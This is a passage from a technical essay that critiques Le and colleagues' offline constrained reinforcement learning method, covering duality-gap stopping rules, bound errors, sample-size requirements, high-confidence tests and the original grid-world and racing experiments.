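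In the two-driver example, an unreliable FQI can make the algorithm stop too early even when the costs are exact. In round 1, at λ = 2, FQI wrongly returns the fast driver. The multiplier rises to 2.72, and in round 2 FQI correctly returns the slow driver. The mixture now has a main cost of 0.5 and a constraint cost of 0.5, so the upper value is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5. For the gap test, FQI runs at the average multiplier of 2.36 and wrongly returns the fast driver again. The fast driver's Lagrangian is 1.77, so the reported gap is 1.5 − 1.77 = −0.27. The slow driver's Lagrangian is 0.41, so the true gap is 1.5 − 0.41 = 1.09. Because the reported gap is below any tolerance, the algorithm stops and returns a mixture whose constraint cost is twice the limit.

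A negative gap always means that the test policy π̃ is not the best response. The mixture's estimated Lagrangian at λ̂ is the average of its members' and can't exceed the upper value, so at least one member's is at or below the upper value. When the gap is negative, that member is a better response than π̃. The algorithm can fix this with little extra computation, because it has already estimated every member's costs. It can compute each member's Lagrangian at λ̂ and use the lowest value among those and the test policy's. The gap can then never be negative, and in the example it comes out at the correct 1.09. This fix doesn't help if FQI didn't find the best response in any round.

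The original algorithm for fair classifiers, from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), measures how much each player could gain by changing its own choice and stops only when the larger gain is within the tolerance. The policy player's gain is L̂(π̂, λ̂) − L̂_min, and the penalty player's is L̂_max − L̂(π̂, λ̂). The rule of Le and colleagues uses the sum of the two. With true best responses neither gain is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either gain and their rule is stricter. With a bad test policy, however, the policy player's gain can be negative and offset a real gain for the penalty player. In the example the gains are −0.68 and 0.41, which sum to −0.27. With a tolerance of 0.1, this sum meets the stopping rule of Le and colleagues, but the game would have continued under the rule for classifiers.

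Repeating the test makes an error more likely, because the algorithm runs the test every round and stops the first time it passes. If each run has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such run in twenty rounds is 64%.

### When every constraint estimate is too low

The gap is even less informative about errors in FQE. Suppose FQE underestimates the constraint cost of every policy by the same amount b. Then Ĝ(π) − τ equals G(π) − (τ + b), so every number in the game is the same as it would be with perfect estimates and a limit of τ + b. The algorithm correctly solves the problem with this looser limit, and we cannot tell from the gap that it is not the intended problem.

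In the example of the three drivers, the braking limit is 20. The fast driver has a main cost of 10 and a braking cost of 30, and the cautious driver has 20 and 5. If FQE underestimates each braking cost by 4, the estimates are 26 and 1. A mixture with 76% fast driving and 24% cautious driving then has an estimated braking cost of 20 and a main cost of 12.4. At a multiplier of 0.4, the estimated Lagrangian is 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 12.4 for the fast driver, 20 − 0.4 × 19 = 12.4 for the cautious driver, and higher for the middling driver. The upper and lower values are both 12.4, so the estimated gap is zero even though the mixture's true braking cost is 24, a fifth over the limit.

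The result also looks better than it should, because the lowest main cost achievable within the real limit is 14. A designer cannot detect this, because the only evidence about the lowest achievable cost comes from the same estimates.

If the estimator gives zero for every policy, as per-decision importance sampling typically did on the racing task, the multiplier falls towards zero and the algorithm returns the fast driver with an estimated duality gap close to zero.

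This happens whenever FQE underestimates the constraint costs of the policies in the mixture, even if the errors are unequal. Policies are chosen partly because their estimated costs are low.

A constant error in the main cost shifts the upper and lower values equally, so it changes neither the gap nor the choice of policy.

### When best responses are only approximate

Le and colleagues' convergence proof allows the estimates to be wrong, but it requires each π_t to be an exact best response to them. FQI does not provide this because it fits its own Q function to the combined cost without using the FQE estimates that define the game.

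If each policy's estimated Lagrangian is within e of the minimum, the third line of the proof gains a term e, and the gap is at most the average regret plus e. More rounds reduce the regret but not e, so the proof no longer guarantees that the algorithm ever reaches a tolerance below e.

Other analyses include this error explicitly. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds the distance from equilibrium by the error of the offline learning method plus the average regret. With good data coverage, the first term typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) likewise assumes only approximate best responses in its analysis of fair classifiers.

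*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also warns that evaluation errors in Le and colleagues' method can grow exponentially over the rounds. The algorithm's structure doesn't support this claim. Each round runs FQE afresh on the logs, and the mixture's estimated cost is an average of its members' estimates, so its error is no larger than the largest error among them. Bad estimates do distort the multipliers, and so the choice of later policies, but this is separate from exponential error growth.

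An error that FQI makes every time may also not show up in the estimated gap at all. If FQI always fails to find a driving policy that is both fast and gentle on the brakes, that policy affects neither the upper nor the lower value, so the gap can still close.

### The gap that belongs to the problem

The gap discussed so far is for a particular mixture and set of multipliers. The constrained problem also has its own duality gap, which is the difference between its value when the policy player moves first and its value when the penalty player moves first. If this difference is positive, no algorithm can reduce its gap below that amount. For the two drivers, the difference is 0.25 without mixing and zero with mixing.

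Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded, Slater's condition holds, and policies are unrestricted, meaning they may choose any distribution over actions in each state. The result is not obvious, because a policy's expected total reward is not a convex function of its action probabilities.

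Their proof uses the best achievable main cost as a function of the threshold. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy whose costs are the averages of theirs. This policy meets the threshold halfway between the two, so the best cost there is no higher than the average of the two best costs, which makes the function convex. A convex function has a straight line touching it from below at any threshold with slack, and the slope of that line gives the multiplier. In the race, the function is 1 − τ for thresholds between 0 and 1. With single drivers only, it stays at 1 until the threshold reaches 1 and then drops to 0, so no line can touch it from below at 0.25.

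When the duality gap is zero, finding the optimal value of a constrained problem is no harder than in ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make this claim about constrained learning as a whole, but their robot example shows that it does not hold for the policy.

The guarantee of a zero duality gap can fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the constraint must hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that returns to zero when the uncertainty vanishes. A designer who plans for the worst plausible model because the estimates are unreliable can therefore lose that guarantee.

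### Restricted policy classes

Neural networks can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a class ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ from that policy's by at most ε in total in each state. They then bound how much the designer loses by solving the problem through its multipliers within such a class. In terms of costs, the bound is

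(c_max + Λ′g_max) · ε/(1 − γ),

where c_max and g_max bound the main and constraint cost of a single step, and Λ′ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for slightly tighter limits.

The printed bound appears to lack a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The paper's first lemma shows that the restricted policy's occupancy, scaled to sum to 1, differs by at most ε/(1 − γ). Converting this to a difference between discounted totals requires dividing by 1 − γ again. For example, suppose a car earns 1 per step until it crashes, and every policy in the class has a 0.5% chance of crashing at each step. Compared with a driver who never crashes, the probabilities of crashing and of driving on each differ by 0.005, so ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the driver who never crashes earns 100 and the class earns about 67, a loss of about 33. If no constraint binds, the printed bound allows a loss of only 1, while the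 corrected bound allows 100. The loss still goes to zero as ε does, but in long tasks the class has to be far more accurate than the printed bound implies.

Paternain and colleagues note that most policy classes in use are not universal, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. The deterministic policies that FQI returns are even further from universal. If a policy picks between two actions with equal probability, its action probabilities differ from those of any deterministic policy by at least 1, summing the absolute differences over actions.

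Mixing closes the gap for any policy class, but it can't add behaviour that the class lacks. If the class for the race contains only the slow driver, the algorithm reports a gap near zero at a main cost of 1. It computes both values in the gap from that same class, so the gap doesn't show that the fast driver is missing.

### Causes of a gap in practice

The two-driver race has an optimal main cost of 0.75 and a constraint cost of 0.25. Five departures from the ideal algorithm give the following results, with B = 4 except where stated:

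| Cause | Example | Gap | Main cost | Constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds | Stop after round 5 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| Cap too low | B = 0.5 | near 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Approximation error | Every driver in the mixture is 0.2 worse than the best available version | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Unmixed policies | Return the slow driver alone, at λ = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted class | No fast driver in the class | near 0 | 1 | 0 |

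The only dangerous result in the table has an estimated duality gap near zero. When the cap on the Lagrange multiplier is too low, the algorithm correctly solves a game in which the penalty for breaking the limit is too small.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the effect of the cap with a related method on simulated control tasks. With a cap of 2, the average cost was about 8 times the limit in a task where a car follows a circle, and about 13 times in the same task with a drone. With a cap of 5, the costs fell to 0.11 and 0.23 times the limit. A cap of 10 removed the remaining cost in the car task but lowered the normalised reward from 0.66 to 0.57. These values depend on the scale of rewards and costs, so 5 is not a sensible default for other tasks.

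The same paper wrongly argues that bounding the multiplier changes nothing in theory, because if the optimal multiplier is positive, 1 is also optimal. In the braking example, the optimal multiplier is 0.4. At a multiplier of 1, the cautious driver's Lagrangian is 5 and the fast driver's is 20, so the optimal mixture is no longer a best response.

Running more rounds helps only with the first cause in the table, and a fixed step size still leaves part of that gap. Paternain and colleagues tested two of the other causes separately on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they computed exact best responses with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they replaced each best response with a single policy-gradient step, the gap fell more slowly and, as their theory predicts, only to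 a neighbourhood of zero. Grouping states to make the policy class coarser increased the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task. These results don't measure errors from logged data.

Le and colleagues suggest deploying a single policy from the mixture as a practical option, but the reported duality gap applies only to the mixture. With λ = 1, the optimal mixture has a gap of zero, the slow driver alone has a gap of 0.25, and the fast driver alone has a gap of 2.25.

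### Checks that add information

The simplest check is to report the estimated excess over each limit next to the gap. In the example with the unreliable FQI, the gap was −0.27, but the estimated constraint cost was 0.5 against a limit of 0.25. Anyone who saw both numbers would have rejected the mixture. Reporting the two players' gains separately also helps, as does repeating the test run from several random starting points and keeping the lowest Lagrangian.

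None of this detects a constraint estimate that is too low for every policy. That requires evidence from outside the game. A designer can set aside some logged episodes before training and run FQE on them once the mixture is final. The new estimate will tend to be higher if the earlier one was low because the game selected policies that happened to look good on the training records. But if it was low because no logged driver took the hairpin at full speed, the held-out episodes will lack that data too, and FQE will probably produce the same underestimate.

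FQE can also be tested on the logged drivers. Their true constraint cost is easy to estimate by averaging the total discounted cost of each held-out episode. FQE can estimate the same quantity if its targets use the action that the logged driver took next. In the braking example, FQE's estimate would be about 4 too low, and the designer could lower the threshold by 4 or find the fault. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the data cover the logged drivers better than any new policy.

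A second estimator is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. Another FQE run with a slightly larger network shares most of the first run's weaknesses. A learned simulator or importance weighting has other weaknesses, but neither depends on Bellman completeness. If two estimators with different weaknesses put the braking cost at 20 and 26 when the limit is 20, the designer learns that the policy may violate the constraint, which no value of the estimated duality gap could show.

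## The combined guarantee on cost and constraints

The duality gap only compares estimates with other estimates. A guarantee about true costs also has to include the errors of FQI and FQE, and Le and colleagues combine all of these in Theorem 4.4. The theorem assumes that the concentrability coefficient β_μ is finite and that the function class is Bellman complete. Let V̄ = C̄ + BḠ, which bounds the combined cost that FQI minimises. Two shorthands, R_I for FQI and R_E for FQE, collect the regression error and what remains of the initial guess:

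R_I = √β_μ ε + 2γ^(K/2) V̄

R_E = √β_μ ε + 2γ^(K/2) V̄/(1 − γ)^(1/2)

With enough records, the returned mixture π̂ satisfies both of the following bounds, except with a probability of at most δ:

C(π̂) − C(π*) ≤ ω + (4 + B) · R_I · γ/(1 − γ)³

G(π̂) − τ ≤ 2(V̄ + ω)/B + R_E · γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2)

As in the separate theorems for FQI and FQE, ε is the regression error and K is the number of regressions per run. Here, C̄ and Ḡ must bound discounted totals rather than single-step costs.

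### Where the cost bound comes from

Let e_I be the largest amount by which the Lagrangian of FQI's policy can exceed its lowest possible value, and let e_E be the largest error in any FQE cost estimate. When the algorithm stops, it has a mixture π̂, averaged multipliers λ̂ and a test policy π̃. The cost bound then follows in five steps.

1. The mixture's true main cost is at most its estimate Ĉ(π̂) plus e_E.
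2. Ĉ(π̂) is at most the upper value L̂_max, because the penalty player could put the whole budget B on the dummy coordinate.
3. L̂_max is at most the test policy's estimated Lagrangian plus ω, by the stopping rule.
4. That estimate exceeds the test policy's true Lagrangian by at most (1 + B)e_E. The main cost contributes one error, and the constraint costs contribute errors weighted by multipliers that add up to at most B.
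5. The test policy's true Lagrangian is at most C(π*) + e_I, because π* meets every limit and so pays no penalty.

Together these give

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + e_I + (2 + B)e_E.

Le and colleagues derive the same inequality from the average regret of the multiplier updates, which they assume is at most ω when the algorithm stops. The stopping rule doesn't ensure this. When the two-driver game stops after round 18, the gap is 0.094 but the average regret is 0.119, above the tolerance of 0.1. The five steps don't need this assumption because they use only the stopping rule.

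The theorem follows from substituting the FQI and FQE error bounds for e_I and e_E. With γ = 0.99, B = 10 and perfect coverage, FQI contributes about 1.98 million times ε, and FQE contributes 12 × 995, or about 12,000 times ε. To get a single formula, Le and colleagues replace the FQE factor with the much larger FQI factor, which gives 13.9 million times ε, seven times the sum of the two parts. The factor 4 + B makes the cap look more harmful to the main cost than it is, because almost all of the error comes from learning the policy, and B does not multiply that part.

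### A constraint bound that every policy meets

The constraint bound has a more serious problem. Because V̄ contains BḠ, the slack in the printed theorem is

2(V̄ + ω)/B = 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B.

The term 2Ḡ does not shrink as B grows. No policy has a constraint cost above Ḡ, so every policy meets the limit τ + 2Ḡ, and the bound as printed gives no information about the learned policy.

Le and colleagues' proof supports a tighter bound than the one in their printed theorem. Lemma C.2 limits the estimated excess to 2(C̄ + ω)/B, but the proof then replaces C̄ with V̄, which is valid but makes the bound much looser. With C̄ = Ḡ = 1, B = 10 and ω = 0.1, the slack is 0.22 under the lemma and 2.22 under the theorem. The theorem in the conference version also uses V̄. Below it, Le and colleagues claim that the constraints hold approximately when B and K are large enough and ε is small enough, which follows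 from the lemma's bound but not from the theorem's.

The lemma itself assumes that the lower value is an exact minimum over policies. To include FQI's error, we can go through the same five steps and keep the penalty in the upper value. If v is the mixture's largest true excess over a limit, this gives

C(π̂) + Bv ≤ C(π*) + ω + e_I + 2(1 + B)e_E.

Main costs differ by at most 2C̄, so

v ≤ (2C̄ + ω + e_I)/B + 2(1 + 1/B)e_E.

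Compared with the printed theorem, this bound includes FQE's error about twice and adds FQI's error divided by B. The FQE error doubles because FQE can underestimate the mixture's constraint cost and overestimate the test policy's, and both errors make the gap look smaller than it is.

If the designer also knows that the optimal multipliers add up to at most Λ, the bound no longer needs 2C̄:

v ≤ (ω + e_I + 2(1 + B)e_E)/(B − Λ).

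In the two-driver race, Λ is 1. With ω = 0.1, e_I = 0.02 and e_E = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.073 for B = 4 and at most 0.043 for B = 8. The bound stays above 0.02, twice FQE's error, however large B is.

### What a larger cap costs

A larger cap tightens the constraint bound but increases both the data and the computation that the theory requires. The full theorem in the appendix of Le and colleagues asks for

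n ≥ (24 · 214 · V̄⁴/ε²) · [log(K(m + 1)/δ) + dim_F log(320V̄²/ε²) + log(14e(dim_F + 1))]

records, where e is the base of the natural logarithm. The table shows the factor in front of the brackets, the slack from Lemma C.2 and the number of rounds from Theorem 4.1. It uses C̄ = Ḡ = 1, two limits and ω = ε = 0.1.

| B | Slack 2(C̄ + ω)/B | Records, before the brackets | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 million | 440 |
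| 2 | 1.1 | 42 million | 7,000 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 7.5 billion | 176,000 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 53 trillion | 17.6 million |

Going from a cap of 10 to 100 divides the slack by 10 but multiplies the required records by about 7,100.

In the two-driver race, the first row's cap of 0.5 is below the required multiplier of 1, so the learner plays "fast" in every round. The theorem still holds because the fast driver's main cost of 0 is below the optimum of 0.75, and its constraint violation of 0.75 is well within the slack of 4.4. Perfect estimates and unlimited data would not change the result.

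### The sample size in numbers

For B = 10, V̄ is 11 and V̄⁴ is 14,641, so the factor before the brackets is about 7.5 billion. That is about 80,000 times the roughly 94,000 transitions in the racing dataset. If the function class has a pseudo-dimension of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, and K = 460 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 15,200. The guarantee then requires about 114 trillion transitions.

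Even that many records would not give a useful guarantee, because ε = 0.1 is only the error of a single regression. With γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage, the FQE bound multiplies that error by 995. The constraint estimate could then be wrong by nearly 100, although no constraint cost exceeds 1. Reducing this error to 0.1 requires a regression error of about 0.0001, which takes about a million times as many records.

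Part of the requirement comes from a loose step that is easy to fix. V̄ and ε are both in units of cost, so V̄⁴/ε² changes when the designer counts in cents instead of dollars, but the number of records needed shouldn't. If we divide all costs by V̄ before applying the theorem and convert back afterwards, V̄⁴ becomes V̄². For B = 10, the factor before the brackets falls from 7.5 billion to 62 million, and raising B from 10 to 100 multiplies it by 84 instead of 7,100. But 62 million is still about 660 times the size of the racing dataset, even before multiplying by the terms in brackets.

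These are worst-case numbers, so the algorithm may work with far fewer records. But for a dataset of realistic size, the theorem can't guarantee that the learned policy stays within a constraint limit.

### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

Even with enough records, a designer would need to know β_μ to calculate the bound. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) object in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that there is no clear way to estimate β_μ tractably, because it covers every sequence of policies. When the dataset is small and the designer most needs a bound, β_μ can be so large that the bound is useless.

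The logs are also not enough to verify completeness. The theorem requires it for all the policies that the algorithm returns, and those policies are unknown until it runs, so in effect the assumption has to hold for every policy that FQI could produce from the function class.

The regression bound also assumes the records are independent draws. The racing records are successive frames from the same laps, so neighbouring records are nearly identical, and 94,000 of them contain less information than 94,000 independent ones.

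The theorem also makes a small error in handling probability. The term log(K(m + 1)/δ) accounts for K regressions and m + 1 costs, but not for the number of rounds T. Le and colleagues show that the estimate for a randomly drawn member of the mixture is accurate with probability 1 − δ, but the bound on the mixture's average cost needs the estimates for all members to be accurate at once. Dividing δ among the rounds fixes this and barely changes the bound. For 176,000 rounds, it adds about 12 to the brackets, which were already at 15,200 in the example.

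### Using the same records again and again

Data reuse is harder to fix. Within a single run of FQE, the proof treats Qₖ₋₁ as fixed even though it was fitted to the same data, which is the gap mentioned earlier. Across rounds, FQE evaluates policies that FQI learned from the same data, but the FQE theorem assumes the policy was fixed in advance.

At the first level, the regression argument requires the expected value of each target, given the state and action, to equal the exact one-step update of Qₖ₋₁. This is true if Qₖ₋₁ doesn't depend on the record used to compute the target. But suppose that in one record a car coasts into a bend and ends up in a good position by luck. That outcome has already influenced Qₖ₋₁, and regression k then evaluates Qₖ₋₁ at the same next state, so the errors in the target and in the function can be correlated.

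Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, identify this as a mistake in Le and colleagues' analysis. In their table of known results, they mark that paper "improper analysis" and give no sample complexity for it. The algorithm may still work well, but the mistake in the proof leaves the stated sample size without a valid derivation.

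They repair this with what they call a double uniform convergence argument, which gives a bound that holds for every possible Qₖ₋₁ at once. This requires a larger sample. For example, with a finite class of M functions, an ordinary bound must cover M possibilities, which contributes log M to the sample size. The double version must cover M² pairs, which contributes 2 log M.

The same idea can handle policies learned from the data. FQI's policy takes the action with the lowest Q value for some function in the class, so there are at most M such policies. A bound that holds for every combination of chosen function, previous function and policy has to cover M³ cases, which contributes 3 log M. The multipliers also depend on the data, so FQI's own bound has to hold for all multipliers up to B, which can be handled with a fine grid of multiplier values. With two limits, a cap of 10 and a spacing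 of 0.01, the grid has about a million points and contributes about 14.

So for finite classes, the price of reusing the data is moderate. For neural networks it can be higher. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues analyse networks whose size grows with the dataset. Let d be the dimension of states and actions together, let α measure how smooth the one-step updates are, and write H for 1/(1 − γ). Ignoring logarithms, evaluating a fixed policy to within an error ε then takes a number of records of order

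H^(2 + 2d/α) · κ^(1 + d/α) · ε^(−2 − 2d/α),

where κ is another concentrability coefficient. Here ε is the error in the final estimate, not in one regression. If α equals d, the requirement grows with 1/ε⁴. It approaches 1/ε² only for very smooth problems. The result therefore doesn't restore the rate in Le and colleagues' theorem, and it still treats the evaluated policy as fixed.

### Splitting the data and tightening the limit

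The other fix is to use separate records for each regression, which makes the required dataset grow in proportion to K. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues compare their result for policy learning with an earlier one by Yang and colleagues that splits the data this way. With splitting, the required dataset size depends less steeply on the error, with an exponent of 2 + d/α instead of 2 + 2d/α, but more steeply on the horizon for sufficiently smooth problems. They conclude that splitting is better for short horizons and reusing data is better for long ones.

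Splitting the data is even less practical across the rounds of the game. If policies are learned on one half and evaluated on the other, the penalty player still uses those evaluations to set the next multipliers, so from the second round on, the policies depend on both halves. Using fresh records for every round would solve this, but the example has more rounds (176,000) than racing records.

The final check on held-out episodes is more realistic. Those episodes had no influence on the policies, so the check meets the FQE theorem's requirement of a fixed policy, although the regressions inside FQE still reuse the held-out records. This holds only for the first evaluation. If a designer sees a bad result, changes B and evaluates again on the same episodes, those episodes have influenced the new policies.

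The designer can also run the game with a stricter limit, τ − s, where the margin s covers the bound on the excess. In the two-driver race with B = 8, the bound was 0.043, so a limit of 0.207 instead of 0.25 would be enough. The optimal main cost would rise from 0.75 to 0.793. Some policy must still stay strictly below the new limit, and there may be no such policy if the original limit is already tight. If nobody can calculate e_E, s is a guess. It probably makes violations less likely, but the probability of a violation remains unknown.

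### Tests that can refuse to return a policy

The general Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues set out in 2019, offers a different kind of assurance, based on high-confidence tests. The user specifies the undesirable behaviour and an acceptable probability δ of error. If the algorithm can't show with confidence 1 − δ that a policy avoids that behaviour, it returns "no solution found". Le and colleagues' algorithm has no such option and returns a mixture as soon as the estimated gap is small, however weak the evidence about the constraint.

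Satija and colleagues describe a test of this kind. The user splits the logged episodes into a training set and a test set, looks for a good policy on the training set, and then uses importance weighting on the test set to estimate each objective for that policy. The policy passes if each estimate, minus a confidence width, is at least as good as what the logged policy achieved. For d objectives, each interval uses an error probability of δ/d, so the chance of any mistake is at most δ. To test against a fixed limit τ instead, the user requires the upper confidence bound on the constraint cost to be below τ.

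This test needs neither concentrability over all policies nor Bellman completeness, and it works with infinitely many states. It requires the probabilities with which the logged policy chose its actions, and that policy must give nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take. The candidate must also be fixed before the test. Satija and colleagues write the test as a constraint inside the policy search, but a program that tried one candidate after another on the same test set would lose the guarantee, for the same reason that reusing data is a problem in the game.

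The main drawback is that the test needs a lot of data to pass a policy. Suppose the braking cost of an episode is between 0 and 100, the limit is 20 and there are 1,500 test episodes. If the new policy is the same as the logged policy, all the weights are 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, then gives a 95% upper bound 3.2 above the estimate, so an estimate of 16 passes. If the weights can be as large as 10, the margin grows to 32, so even a policy with an estimate of zero fails. Over a hundred steps, the weights can be far larger than 10.

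Satija and colleagues use a narrower interval in their experiments, based on Student's t distribution. This interval is only approximate when the data aren't normally distributed, and it can fail badly with plain importance weighting. If a deterministic policy gets zero weight on every logged episode, its estimated braking cost and the estimated variance are both zero, so the interval has no width and the policy passes the test even though the data contain almost no information about it.

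The main method of Satija and colleagues avoids importance weights by staying close to the logged policy. It builds a model from the data and lets the action probabilities in a state change only a little where the model is uncertain. The total change, weighted by the uncertainty e(x, a) of each action, must satisfy

Σ_a e(x, a) · |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε,

where π_b is the logged policy and ε is now a number that the user picks. The new policy must also be no worse than π_b on each objective according to the model. With probability 1 − δ, it then loses at most εv_max/(1 − γ) on any objective, where v_max is the largest possible value. The method requires finitely many states.

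This bound can also be too loose to guarantee anything. Satija and colleagues ran grid-world experiments with γ = 0.99 and ε between 0.01 and 1, and at ε = 0.1 the bound allows a loss of ten times v_max, more than any policy can lose. The measured results were much better. The experiments used 100 random grids with 10 to 2,000 logged episodes and counted a failure when the new policy was worse than the logged one on either objective. Both of their methods stayed below the allowed failure rate of 10% at every dataset size.

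They also report an advantage over Le and colleagues' method, especially with little data. However, the comparison uses a standard that the game isn't designed to meet. If the logged policy steps into fewer pits than the limit allows, the game can produce a policy that steps into more, up to the limit, and the comparison counts this as a failure.

Data on sepsis treatment in intensive care show how much estimated return this caution can sacrifice. Satija and colleagues set one objective for survival and another for avoiding treatments that appear fewer than ten times in the training records. Clinicians had an estimated survival return of 64.8 and a rare-treatment cost of 13.6. When the user prioritized only survival, an ordinary learner had an estimated return of 97.7 but a rare-treatment cost of 27.6. The method that stays close to the logged policy reached 66.1 and 13.4, and the one with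 importance weights reached 65.95 and 13.4. The paper elsewhere reports the same return of 65.95 for the clinicians on a test set, so the importance-weighted method probably just kept their policy. The ordinary learner's advantage may not be real, because it comes from off-policy estimates of a policy that often chooses treatments with few records.

Le and colleagues guarantee how the mixture compares with the best policy that meets the limits, even if every logged policy breaks them. The guarantee from Satija and colleagues compares the new policy only with the logged one. They make no claim about optimality, which they doubt anyone can establish from fixed data without unrealistic assumptions. If the logged policy is dangerous, a new policy that is no worse may still be dangerous. Satija and colleagues note that their main method can also check a fixed limit and return "no solution found"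 if the evidence is too weak.

A designer can use the game to propose a mixture and a high-confidence test to decide whether to deploy it. An episode's weight under the mixture is the average of its weights under the members, so the test requires no new theory, but its interval must be valid. A designer who tests several mixtures on the same episodes has to divide δ among them in advance.

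## The original experiments on a grid world and a racing simulator

The combined guarantee requires far more data than anyone has, so the argument for the algorithm depends largely on its performance in practice. In 2019, Le and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks from OpenAI's collection of test environments: crossing a small grid and the car race.

### Crossing the frozen lake

The first task, FrozenLake, is an 8 by 8 grid in which some squares are holes. An agent moves north, south, east or west, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The main cost is −1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The constraint cost is 1 for falling into a hole, with a limit of 0.1, which Le and colleagues interpret as an acceptable probability of falling. They used a dataset of 5,000 trajectories and ran the game with a cap B of 30 and a step size η of 50.

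The estimated duality gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. When Le and colleagues ran the learned policies in the environment, the policies stayed within the limit on falls throughout. Their main cost approached that of a deep Q-network trained by trial and error on the grid without this limit. The returned policy also did much better on both costs than the policy that collected the data.

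The paper gives two different accounts of that data-collecting policy. It followed the shortest path to the goal with some random moves added, according to the main text, but the appendix describes a policy that moved at random 95% of the time and followed a trained agent the other 5%. The main text also puts the limit of 0.1 at roughly 75% of that policy's constraint cost, which implies a cost of about 0.13. An agent that moves almost entirely at random would probably fall into a hole much more often than that before reaching the goal, so the main text's account fits this number better, unless heavy discounting made late falls count for little. The difference matters because learning a near-optimal route from nearly random walks is more impressive than learning it from slightly noisy shortest paths.

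### A limit that costs nothing

The grid is an easy test of constrained learning because avoiding holes also helps the agent reach the goal. An episode that ends in a hole never reaches the goal, so even an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal benefits from avoiding holes. The results confirm this. If the constrained policy performs as well as an agent with no limit, the optimal multiplier is zero. Running FQI once without any penalty could have solved the problem.

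The experiment shows that FQI could learn a good policy from mediocre data and that errors in FQE did not seriously disrupt the multiplier updates. But it doesn't show whether the game can balance two conflicting costs.

The experiment also doesn't test the convergence rate in Theorem 4.1. For a gap of 0.1, with Ḡ = 1 and B = 30, the theorem's step size is 0.1/(4 × 30), or about 0.00083. The experiment used a step size of 50, which is 60,000 times as large.

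Such a large step did no harm here because the multiplier could shrink quickly. Suppose every best response reaches the goal and never falls, so that its constraint cost stays 0.1 below the limit. The multiplier starts at 15, half the cap, and each update multiplies the ratio λ/(30 − λ) by exp(−5). The multiplier drops to 0.2 in the second round and 0.001 in the third. The gap is 0.1 times the average multiplier, or about 1.5 divided by the number of rounds, and it falls below 0.1 in round 16. With the prescribed step size, this would take about 250,000 rounds, and the theorem's bound is about a million.

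The same step size works badly when the limit matters. In the two-driver race with B = 4, a step size of 50 makes the multiplier cycle through roughly 2, 0, 4 and 4. The mixture still contains the right share of fast driving, but the multiplier averages 2.5 instead of 1, and the gap settles at about 0.375, compared with just under 0.05 for a step size of 1.

The printed update has a sign error, but the code almost certainly used the plus sign. With the printed minus sign, the gap in this calculation would rise from 1.5 towards 3, whereas the measured gap fell.

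### Racing from pixels

The racing task is much harder. The learner's input is three images of the track, taken three frames apart, and each decision applies for three frames. The 12 actions combine three steering positions with gas on or off and brake on or off. The car earns a reward of 1000/281 (about 3.56) for each new tile of the 281-tile track and loses 0.1 per time step. An episode ends when the car has covered 95% of the track or run out of time.

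The data came from an online learner, a double deep Q-network (DDQN), whose actions were partly random. Both versions of the paper by Le and colleagues report about 94,000 transitions, but the preprint reports about 1,500 trajectories, an average of about 63 transitions each, and the conference version about 5,000, an average of about 19. The trajectories are short and all start at the same point, so the data probably cover the start of the track better than the rest.

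Le and colleagues set the limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre at 75% of the values for the trained DDQN agent. With B = 10, both multipliers start at 3.33, so even for the first policy, the penalty for a braking decision is almost as large as the reward for a new tile. The returned mixture broke the braking limit in the first several rounds. After that, it met both limits while its main cost continued to improve, and it was eventually about as fast as the DDQN agent, which had trained without limits. It also clearly outperformed the data-collecting policy on main cost, braking and distance from the lane centre.

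The limits are restrictive here, since the unconstrained agent exceeds both by a third. Le and colleagues describe the three costs as being in direct conflict, so it is surprising that the mixture lost so little speed. The DDQN agent may have braked and strayed more than fast driving requires, or it may not have learned to drive as fast as possible. In either case, its main cost is a useful benchmark but not the optimum, so the comparison doesn't show how close the mixture came to the best policy within the limits.

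The step size was 0.01. For a gap of 0.1, this is four times what the theorem prescribes if Ḡ is 1, and 40,000 times what it prescribes if Ḡ is 100, as the discounted braking cost requires.

The learning rate of 0.01 may have been cautious. The project page of Le and colleagues shows the car in rounds 1 and 5. If each policy in between exceeded the braking limit by 5 and exactly met the lane limit, five updates would raise the braking multiplier only from 3.33 to 3.91. Unless the excess was much larger, some of the early improvement may have come from differences between FQI training runs rather than from the penalties.

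### Fixed penalties instead of the game

Le and colleagues also tried fixing the penalty weights and training once. Their main baseline was least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), an older batch method that represents the Q function as a weighted sum of given features. They took the features from a neural network that FQI had trained successfully and used the penalty weights that the game had found. The resulting policies had a good main cost but did not satisfy the constraints acceptably.

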